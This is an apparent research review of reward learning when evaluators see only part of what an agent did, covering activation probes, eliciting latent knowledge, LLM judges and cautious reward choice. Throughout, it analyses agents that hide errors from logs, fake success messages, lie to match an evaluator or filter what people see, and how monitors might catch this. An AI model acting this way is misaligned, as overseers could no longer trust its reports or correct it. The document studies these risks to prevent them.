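Lang and Forré want to use a language model's internal representations as features. These representations are the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from input text. A model that imitates the evaluator would supply the perceived strengths of the features, and a capable model with the full record would supply the true strengths. Nobody would have to name the features or set their strengths by hand.

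### One probe, two models

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the imitating model on each observation that the evaluator judged, and record its activations, e(o).
2. Fit a *linear probe*, a list w with one weight per activation, so that the weighted sums e(o) · w predict the evaluator's choices under the logistic choice rule.
3. Run the capable model on the full record of each trajectory, record its activations, h(τ), and use h(τ) · w as the return, with the same weights.

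Suppose the models in the constructed log example have only two activations, where real ones have thousands per layer. A skip produces (0, 0), a visible error (1, 1) and a hidden error (2, 0). The evaluator gives a hidden error a probability of 1/4 after seeing an empty log, so a good imitation would produce a quarter of (2, 0), or (0.5, 0). The evaluator values the "Error" log at −4, so the two weights must add up to −4. They value the empty log at −1.5, so the first weight must be −3 and the second −1. The capable model's activations for a hidden error then give 2 · (−3) + 0 · (−1) = −6, the correct value.

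An error adds (1, 1) to the two activations and concealment adds (1, −1), so neither activation represents either concept on its own. The probe works because each concept has a fixed direction. If every feature the evaluator cares about is a weighted sum of activations, then any weighted sum of those features is also a weighted sum of activations, so the activations can cover the evaluator.

The directions must be the same in both models, though. If concealment added (−1, 1) in the imitating model, the weights would measure something different when applied to the capable one. The feedback also has to determine the weights. A few hundred comparisons can't determine all 4,000, so the designer would have to check whether the returns depend on the undetermined ones.

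### Three ways to imitate the evaluator

Lang and Forré's simplest option is to train the model on the same short log the evaluator saw, even if the developer has a fuller record. After training, the model takes the full record as input and scores its contents. A naive learner would use the full record during training too. Restricting the training input is the only change from ordinary reward modelling, since a standard reward model for text is already a language model with a linear layer on top, trained on comparisons.

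Matching the inputs is enough if the evaluator's mistakes come only from missing information and the model infers what is missing as the evaluator does. If the model gave a hidden error a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, its activations for the empty log would be (1, 0), and the probe would value a hidden error at −3, as would any learner with that wrong belief. Matching the inputs also doesn't help with the reviewer who reads a whole program and misses the vulnerability. The model detects the vulnerability in the same program and wrongly learns that the reviewer doesn't mind it.

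For that reviewer, a designer could instead prompt the model to answer as a typical evaluator would, perhaps one with ten minutes and no training in security. The model then has to answer without using information that this evaluator would lack.

An earlier, weaker *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved partway through training) might miss the vulnerability without pretending, because it had not yet learned to recognise one. But its gaps may differ from a person's, since it could also misread comments that any programmer would understand. Its directions may also shift by the end of training, so a probe fitted to the checkpoint might not work on the finished model.

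Combining a weak checkpoint with a prompt looks unpromising. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested models on stories in which a character may not know that someone has moved an object. Every model did best when the character knew as much as the reader. Even the final checkpoint of one 13-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than chance on false beliefs when the cue to the character's belief was implicit.

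### Can a probe find beliefs?

Lang and Forré assumed, based on earlier research, that concepts have directions, and newer work supports this for simple beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) trained probes on single attention heads, small components within a layer, in models that process video and text. A linear boundary separated the different combinations of beliefs.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar experiment on two language models with seven billion parameters. The experiment used stories like one in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. Linear probes could decode both the character's belief and the all-knowing reader's belief from the models' activations. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models did on such tasks, so the models probably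 use this information.

The survey also reports that the representation of the all-knowing view was fairly stable, but the representation of other people's beliefs changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording should not have mattered. This second representation became more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning. The procedure therefore relies on the less stable representation for the evaluator's beliefs, which are the hardest part to check.

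*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) locates believed and real values in the same place inside a model. If this is also true of beliefs about logs, a single probe could read both the believed and the real values.

None of this shows that activations represent the *strength* of a belief in the way the procedure needs. The chocolate is in one of two cupboards, so a probe only has to tell two cases apart. In the log example, the activations must lie a quarter of the way from those for a skip to those for a hidden error. If a model represented every uncertain case as halfway, the result would again be (1, 0), with a value of −3, even though a probe could still separate belief from disbelief perfectly.

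### Pretending not to know

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can play a character without using information the character lacks. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model plays someone who overhears them but knows no Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. To remove lucky guesses, Zhang takes the rate at which replies name the scene's own fact and subtracts the rate at which they name the twin's.

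When eleven models with public weights played a character, they used speech the character couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech the character couldn't hear at a rate 72 points above. But when asked directly whether the character understood the speech, ten of the eleven answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Information hidden from the characters also affected where they searched, so such information could distort a simulated evaluator's choices as well as its explanations.

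Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake in the standard format. But changes to the prompt that should not have mattered raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. Gemma-4-31B, a model with public weights, went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene description changed. Adding a rule that the character knows only what they could perceive and understand lowered the rate by about 20 points, from above 80. Adding this rule is close to prompting a model to think like an evaluator.

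Removing the information worked much better than prompting. When the models with public weights read only what the character could observe, the average rate in the second set of scenes fell from 61 points to zero, and the models still reported what the character was allowed to know. This favours limiting the model's input to what the evaluator saw, rather than relying on prompting, when the evaluator's problem is missing information.

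Giving a model the same inputs as the evaluator can't remove what the model learned in training. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models play survey respondents and rate obscure products, ingredients and organisations on a seven-point scale. Each real item had an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. The models were told that the respondent had never heard of the item. In 96 questions about real items to each of two models, the simulated respondents never claimed to know one. Yet across five models, the simulated respondents rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points above their twins.

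For items with a bad reputation, the difference depended on the question. Household chemicals with known hazards scored 0.57 points below their twins, while companies scored 0.63 above theirs. Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, and real names may simply sound more convincing than invented ones. Still, the result suggests that asking a simulated evaluator what it knows is an unreliable way to check it. Even if a model is given only an installation log, its judgment of the log may reflect training data showing that a particular package often fails silently.

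Both studies measured what models wrote, while the procedure uses activations. A model might represent the evaluator's belief correctly even if its answer reflects the hidden fact. But even a modest leak of that fact into the activations would matter. Suppose the evaluator judges empty logs that hide an error, and the imitating model also has the full record. If its activations lie a sixth of the way from the evaluator's belief to the truth, they are (0.75, 0) instead of (0.5, 0). The first weight is then −2 and a hidden error is worth −4, the same as a visible one. With a larger leak, a hidden error is penalized less than a visible one, so the agent hides its errors.

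The model also has to make human mistakes about as often as people do. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models can reproduce many typical human errors, but usually make them less often than people do. Suppose reviewers notice one vulnerability in ten and therefore take off 1 point on average for a flaw worth −10. If the simulated reviewer noticed half of them, the learner would infer that the flaw was worth only −2. The paper also describes ongoing work on a second model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know something, and lets the first model use the information with that probability. A designer could set this probability from tests of real reviewers.

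### From part of the record to all of it

The probe also has to work on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. In the example, the evaluator's feedback covers activations only up to (0.5, 0) in the direction of a hidden error, but the learner applies the weights at (2, 0), four times as far. If the activations don't follow a straight line between those points, the extrapolation fails. Full records are also longer than the logs evaluators see and contain kinds of text that never appear in those logs.

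The closest evidence is indirect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests SOLiD, a method that uses a lie detector to flag a model's responses for review during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% with a 405-billion-parameter model. But when the detector's training data differed from the data used to train the model, the detector could flag so many honest responses that reviewing them all became impractical. A reward probe trained on short logs and then used on full records faces this kind of mismatch by design.

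As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt at the whole procedure. The studies of beliefs, role-play and lie detectors each test one part of it under different conditions, and none fits a reward to an evaluator's feedback.

### What happened, or what someone would think happened

The probe may fail to extract what the agent did, even from a capable model that knows it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the general problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" facts are those that the people asking can't observe. A model trained on a person's marks for its answers may learn to say what it believes, or to predict what that person would believe. Both strategies get the same marks whenever that person is right.

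A probe can go wrong in the same way. Capable models probably represent how a text will strike its readers, so suppose a third activation tracks how good the log looks to the evaluator. It is 0 for a skip, −4 for a visible error and −1.5 for an empty log. A probe with a weight of 1 on this activation and 0 on the others predicts all of the evaluator's choices. When the model reads the full record of a hidden error, the third activation is still −1.5, because the evaluator would see an empty log. The probe therefore assigns a hidden error a value of −1.5, as the naive learner does.

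The original weights of −3 and −1 fit the feedback equally well, so the data don't favour them. Adding the activation made the stand-in model incomplete.

### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about training by feedback. In the paper's setting, an agent answers questions about a hidden fact. An evaluator forms a best guess from what it can see, and the agent earns 1 point if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent is *honest* if it always gives the answer it considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer it expects the evaluator to consider most probable.

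The first theorem covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. In that case, every agent that maximises its reward is an evaluation simulator. Suppose someone asks the agent whether it hid an error. The evaluator sees an empty log, thinks there is a 1/4 chance of a hidden error, and marks "no" as correct. If the agent knows it hid an error, it can get the reward only by lying.

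The second theorem covers evaluators who are always right during training but wrong in some situation outside it. During training, the same behaviour is best for giving true answers and for matching the evaluator, so an agent with either goal gets full marks. If the training method doesn't favour either agent, it may produce the one that matches the evaluator (the evaluation simulator), which will give false answers when the evaluator is wrong.

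This result establishes a possibility but not its probability. Its strongest assumption is indifference between solutions, since real training methods favour some over others. They might favour honesty, because reporting one's own belief is simpler than working out someone else's, but they might not. The paper also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it observes directly, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call the last of these overly optimistic. The first theorem also requires the agent's answers to affect only its reward.

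The first theorem does not apply to an explicit belief model when the designer has a trustworthy record of what happened. The agent's reward then depends on the record, not on matching the evaluator's guess, so the evaluator's mistakes don't cause the agent to lie, even if the evaluator is wrong about every log.

In Lang and Forré's procedure, a model's activations replace that record. The theorems still don't strictly apply, because they concern training that depends only on behaviour, and a probe reads the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using methods that read internals to provide feedback. But the reasoning behind the second theorem still applies, since two probes can agree on all the feedback and disagree about hidden errors. The belief model has moved the problem from identifying the evaluator's values to identifying which activations track the facts.

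Showing the evaluator some full records would help a little. With the full record, they would value an error hidden from the log at −6, which rules out a probe that tracks how the *log* looks, but not one that tracks how things look to the evaluator given whatever they were shown. This second probe would predict −6 when the evaluator saw the full record and −1.5 when they saw only the log. To rule it out, a designer would need independent reason to think that an activation represents the fact itself, such as experiments in which the activation changes when the fact changes but not when only the evaluator's view changes.

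### When the evaluator is a language model

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of other models. When the evaluator is a language model, the designer knows exactly what it saw, because it was in the prompt. The designer also doesn't need a second model to imitate the judge, because they can record the judge's own activations while it reads. The designer can also show the full record to a fresh copy of the judge without making the copy that reads the logs more suspicious.

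What the judge believes about the missing part is still unknown, and it can vary in unexpected ways. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared judges with and without access to the material that an answer was supposed to respect, such as a source article or a set of instructions. The model, the scoring and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. In one case, an assistant had found passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and then answered that they gave no figure. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of the passages gave a price range.

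That judge accepted too much, but on news summaries the same model flagged far too much. Without the article, it flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors and 80% of those that didn't. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of an error by only 1.2 without the article, compared with 2.7 with it.

Using a better judge made little difference. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each judge's score was the average of how often it flagged unsupported claims and how often it accepted supported ones, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

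Extra context could also move a judge's beliefs further from the truth. On one set of questions, a judge wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answers, and 54% when it also saw the questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and mark down any that differed, although the two prompts were also worded differently.

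The researchers then let the judged models revise their work in response to the reports. The table shows the share of instructions followed, questions answered correctly and arithmetic problems solved after one round of revision.

| Feedback | Instructions | Questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
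| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct verdict from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, feedback from the uninformed judge was worse than none. The models fixed 90 failures but broke 331 instructions they had previously followed, compared with 56 broken when the researchers only told them to revise. In a smaller run, each of two more rounds made the results worse. This judge saw only the response, which is less than a judge would see in most real uses. In a follow-up, the judge also saw the user's request with the detailed requirements removed, and its feedback still lowered the share by 8 points. On the question task, the judge saw the question and lacked only the source, and its feedback caused about the same loss as telling the models to revise.

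Programs scored these revisions, so the results don't depend on another judge's opinion. The theory behind the study did less well. The researchers tested 81 predictions they had written down in advance, and 32 met the standard they had set.

The study didn't model the judges' beliefs or train a model on their verdicts, so it doesn't test belief-aware learning, but it does show which problem the method could address. A belief model could help a learner work out how much a judge minds an unsupported claim. It couldn't reveal which claims are unsupported, because the verdicts of a judge without the source contain little information about that, so something else has to read the source to identify them.

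When the judge is a language model, showing it the source is often easier than modeling what it thinks without one. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Information didn't make up for a lack of skill. On arithmetic, one informed judge still left the solutions slightly worse, while an informed judge from another company improved them.

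## Does the correction hold when the trained system can change what the evaluator sees?

Evaluators interpret a gap in a log partly based on what they expect of the agent, and training changes the agent. A belief model that is accurate when the feedback is collected can therefore become wrong after a few more rounds of training. The agent may also learn to control what goes into the log.

### An evaluator who always knows the policy

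Lang and colleagues showed that an evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly gives every policy the right rating on average.

Suppose an agent in the constructed log example skips silently in 60% of its runs and hides an error in the other 40%. Every log is empty, so an evaluator who knows these rates values each run at 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · (−6) = −2.4. This is 2.4 points too low for each skip and 3.6 too high for each hidden error, but the mistakes cancel on average because 0.6 · 2.4 = 0.4 · 3.6. In the general proof, averaging the evaluator's beliefs over all the logs that a policy produces likewise gives the true frequency of each trajectory. Lang and colleagues note that such an evaluator could rate the policy correctly without seeing any logs.

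For the correction to hold, the evaluator's beliefs would have to change with every policy that training tries, but a reward model gives each log a fixed score. If it learned −2.4 for an empty log, a new policy that hides an error every time would still score −2.4, although an evaluator who knew about the change would rate it at −6. Even an ideal evaluator's feedback goes out of date once training moves away from the policy they judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a similar tension in ordinary reward learning, where designers first estimate a reward from data and then optimise against it.

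### Training in rounds

Designers can keep collecting feedback as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did, but they must then update the belief model as the evaluator's beliefs change. Suppose a belief-aware learner correctly assumes in the first round that the evaluator sees a 1/4 chance that an empty log hides an error. It infers that a hidden error is worth −6 and trains an agent that never hides one. The evaluator comes to trust this agent completely and rates its empty logs at 0. A learner that still assumed 1/4 would solve 0.25 · H = 0 and conclude that a hidden error is as good as a skip, so the next agent would rather hide an error than show it.

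The correction can undo its own success because, as the agent behaves better, the evaluator trusts it more and seems to mind hidden errors less.

To avoid this, the learner has to interpret each batch of feedback using what the evaluator believed at the time. The first batch then gives 0.25 · H = −1.5, so H is still −6. The second gives 0 · H = 0, which is true for any H and leaves the estimate unchanged. If the learner pooled equal amounts of both batches and assumed a belief of 1/4 throughout, comparisons with the reported skip would put H at about −2.6. The old feedback is worth keeping because the second batch provides no information about hidden errors.

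Old feedback doesn't show the value of outcomes that no evaluator had considered. Suppose a real success is worth 5, and a stronger agent learns to write a false success message. Earlier evaluators believed every success message, so their choices contain no information about the value of false ones. A naive learner would value a false success at 5. A belief-aware learner might leave a false success at its starting value. If that value is 0, the agent would rather fake a success than show an error worth −4, even though the belief model was correct for the old feedback.

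Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes a more direct kind of influence. Their example is an AI system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

Even an agent with exactly the right values may sometimes hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a person and an AI assistant who both act, see only part of the world, and want to maximise the same reward, which only the person knows. RLHF is a special case in which the person's only action is to choose between trajectories.

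An action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second by garbling the first, but couldn't produce the first by garbling the second.

In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it scores −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, they run it only after a success and get 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures. If the assistant observes nothing that the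 person couldn't work out from their own observations, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which it never interferes.

An assistant can have an incentive to change what a person sees when it knows something the person doesn't. Suppose the person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the other software. If it can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The incentive disappears if communication is unlimited and effortless, although Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

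An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. In another example, a person choosing between two computers cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors and only a little about the brand of its main processor. If neither machine is built for graphics processors, the assistant learns only the minor preference from the person's choice. If it makes one machine look as if it is built for them, it learns the major preference and can use it in later decisions. This incentive can persist when only the assistant can send messages, but it disappears when both the assistant and the person can.

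The third incentive comes from the logistic choice rule. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual and a summary both identify the better option, but only the manual gives the size of the difference. With β = 1, a person who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 points on average. With the manual they get 3.86, because they choose the worse option more often when they know the difference is only 1. The assistant therefore does better by showing the summary, even though neither side has private information.

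Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product the assistant doesn't hide, and the assistant sees the second number for some products. They ran 30,000 trials of each setting. With no private information, the assistant did worse with each additional product it hid. The more private information it had, the more products it benefited from hiding, up to a point.

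The assistant's best strategy also depended on how reliably the person chose. When the person chose almost at random and the assistant knew the second number for two products, it did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for the person. The rules of the game imply an average of about 1.21 points for this strategy, compared with 1 for a random choice. But a person who reliably picked the highest number they could see would average 1.33 with nothing hidden, so hiding four products would lower their score.

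A belief-aware learner that recovers the evaluator's values perfectly could therefore still produce an agent that filters what the evaluator sees. Filtering alone doesn't show that the learning failed, and the designer would have to find out whether the filtering helps the evaluator. However, the results describe jointly optimal policies for an assistant that already shares the person's goals. An agent in training may have a wrong reward, which would give it other reasons to hide things.

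Interference also complicates the belief model. Someone who takes the filtered list at face value thinks the missing versions are unavailable, while someone who knows the assistant's policy realises that they may be incompatible. Because the same list can lead to either belief, the learner also has to know what the person believes about the policy.

Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs when the assistant interferes with what they see. They will be less certain, but not systematically wrong. If the policy changes between rounds, knowing the starting policy and the update rule is enough. Real evaluators can't follow the updates of a neural network, but a designer could measure how often each new agent hides errors and tell the evaluators the rate.

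### Buying a fuller view

Measuring that rate requires some full records, which are also worth showing to evaluators. An evaluator who can see that an error was hidden doesn't have to guess, so their judgement doesn't depend on how much they trust the agent and remains valid after the agent changes.

Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive full observations with many cheap partial ones. They cite *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), which studied a similar trade-off with language models that learned to answer yes-or-no questions. Mallen and Belrose priced a good label at $1 in an invented currency and a weak label from a small model at $0.10. They trained a larger model first on the weak labels and then on the good ones.

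Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, buying only good ones worked best with $1,024 or more, and a mixture worked best in between. With about $257, the best mixture reached 77% accuracy. Nine in ten of its labels were weak, but roughly half the money went to good ones. Using the good labels on the questions the model was least certain about raised accuracy to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. The weak labels contained ordinary mistakes, and no agent was learning to exploit them, so the experiment probably makes cheap feedback look safer than it is when an agent can hide errors.

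Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, analyse a case closer to belief modelling. An expensive label gives K separate values, and a cheap one gives only their weighted average. An evaluator's rating of an empty log is also a weighted average, with their beliefs as the weights. Whether cheap labels are worth buying depends on the ratio

λ = (cost of a full label · its noise · Σ wᵢ²) / (cost of a cheap label · its noise)

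where the wᵢ are the weights and noise means variance. If the learner knows the weights, it should buy some cheap labels when λ is greater than K. If it doesn't, λ has to be greater than d · K / (d − K + 1), where d is the number of properties that describe each example.

If a skip has a weight of 3/4 and a hidden error has a weight of 1/4, K is 2 and the squared weights add up to 0.625. If partial and full labels are equally noisy, partial labels are then worth buying only if a full label costs more than 3.2 times as much. With unknown weights and four descriptive properties, the threshold rises to about 4.3 times. However cheap they are, partial labels can reduce the total cost by at most half if the weights are known, and by at most three eighths if they aren't. Xu and colleagues assume fixed weights and a linear model, so these figures are only a rough guide for evaluators whose trust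 changes.

They also measure accuracy across all the values. A designer who mainly wants to learn the value of a hidden error should favour full records more strongly, because an empty log's rating depends mostly on the value of the skip. In the comparisons described earlier, one full view was as informative as about eleven partial ones, even when the evaluators' beliefs were known.

The designer also has to decide which records to show in full. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses expert labels where a cheap AI label is most uncertain. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) takes a fixed number of reward labels and looks for the states where they would lead to the best policy. But if the cheap label comes from an evaluator who has never thought of hidden errors, that evaluator will be most confident about the logs that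 need checking. Some of the records shown in full should therefore be chosen at random from the current agent's runs. If the agent hides an error in 2% of its runs, 100 random records have an 87% chance of including at least one of those runs.

A full record may not be enough for evaluators who lack expertise. People with narrow expertise can sometimes tell that an option is wrong without knowing which one is right. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) combine many of these weak labels, which only mark an option as wrong, with a few ordinary ones.

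A trained monitor can read every record instead. Li and colleagues update their monitor faster than the agent, so the monitor can adapt to new forms of deception. They prove that at equilibrium the monitor reports accurately and the agent doesn't deceive, under two main conditions. The penalty must exceed what the agent gains from deception, and the verifier's average error on any claim must be less than half the reward for a correct claim. In their experiments, the method still worked when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

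Lang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also question the system about what it did. This might remove the need to model the evaluator's beliefs, but it runs into the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because naive training would reward any false denial the evaluator believed.

### Choosing cautiously

If some ambiguity remains, the agent must act without knowing which of the compatible return functions is right. Recent methods for acting cautiously under this ambiguity protect against different things, and the choice of method matters a lot in the log example.

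When the agent never reports its skips, the feedback shows only that 0.25 · H + 0.75 · K = −1.5, where H is the value of a hidden error and K the value of a skip. Preparing for the worst case then requires limits on H and K, and the table compares two sets of limits. "Worst loss" is the furthest an action could fall short of the best one available.

| Action | Worst value, limits −10 to 10 | Worst loss, limits −10 to 10 | Worst value, limits −10 to 0 | Worst loss, limits −10 to 0 |
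|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | −5.3 | 15.3 | −2 | 2 |
| Visible error | −4 | 14 | −4 | 4 |
| Hidden error | −10 | 11.3 | −6 | 6 |

With the wide limits, an agent that maximises its worst value shows an error, and one that minimises its worst loss hides an error. Both actions are worse than skipping, which has a true value of 0. With an upper limit of 0, both rules choose to skip. A designer could justify that limit because none of the three actions installs the package. This modest assumption about the evaluator's values matters more here than the choice between the two rules.

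*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that worst-case methods can break down without such limits. It instead uses the centroid, or average, of the compatible rewards. In the log example, the centroid also depends on the limits. With the wide limits, a hidden error gets 0 and a skip gets −2, so the agent hides an error. With the upper limit of 0, a hidden error gets −3 and a skip gets −1, so the agent skips.

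*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) develops the worst-loss approach for many kinds of feedback and tasks. Its algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another by finding the largest and smallest differences consistent with the feedback and taking their midpoint.

The test of Rob-ReL used a simulated road with three kinds of object and six pieces of feedback from an invented person called Alice. The feedback was compatible with any difference in value between two policies from −0.62 to 1.02. Since that range includes zero, the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred. Rob-ReL estimated the difference at 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. Rob-ReL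 doesn't search for a good policy, so it would be only one part of a cautious training method.

Methods for language models usually lower the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules follow from one formula:

cautious reward = −t · ln(average of exp(−r / t))

The average is over the rewards r that the learner considers possible. A large t gives their ordinary average, and a t close to zero gives the worst case. If a hidden error is equally likely to be worth 0 or −6, their ordinary average is −3, and t = 1 gives about −5.3.

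This works only if the learner can detect its own uncertainty. Several reward models that start from the same estimate of a hidden error's value and train on the same feedback could all stay near that estimate, and their agreement would look like confidence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar responses, but hidden errors may look familiar if the training data contain many of them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers the worst loss over rewards close to the learned one, but rewards that fit ambiguous feedback equally well can be far apart.

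A belief-aware learner can calculate the ambiguity from its belief model, so it could supply the uncertainty these methods need. None of these methods appears to have been tested with evaluators who see only part of what happened. Any mistake in the belief model would carry over to the calculation, because the true return function might then lie outside the compatible set.

Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for a task. If the agent in the table has to pick one action, the uninformativeness is 11.3 points with the wide limits and 2 with the upper limit of 0. When it is too high, they recommend collecting more feedback if possible. Here, enough comparisons that show the evaluator the whole of an otherwise hidden error would reduce it to zero.
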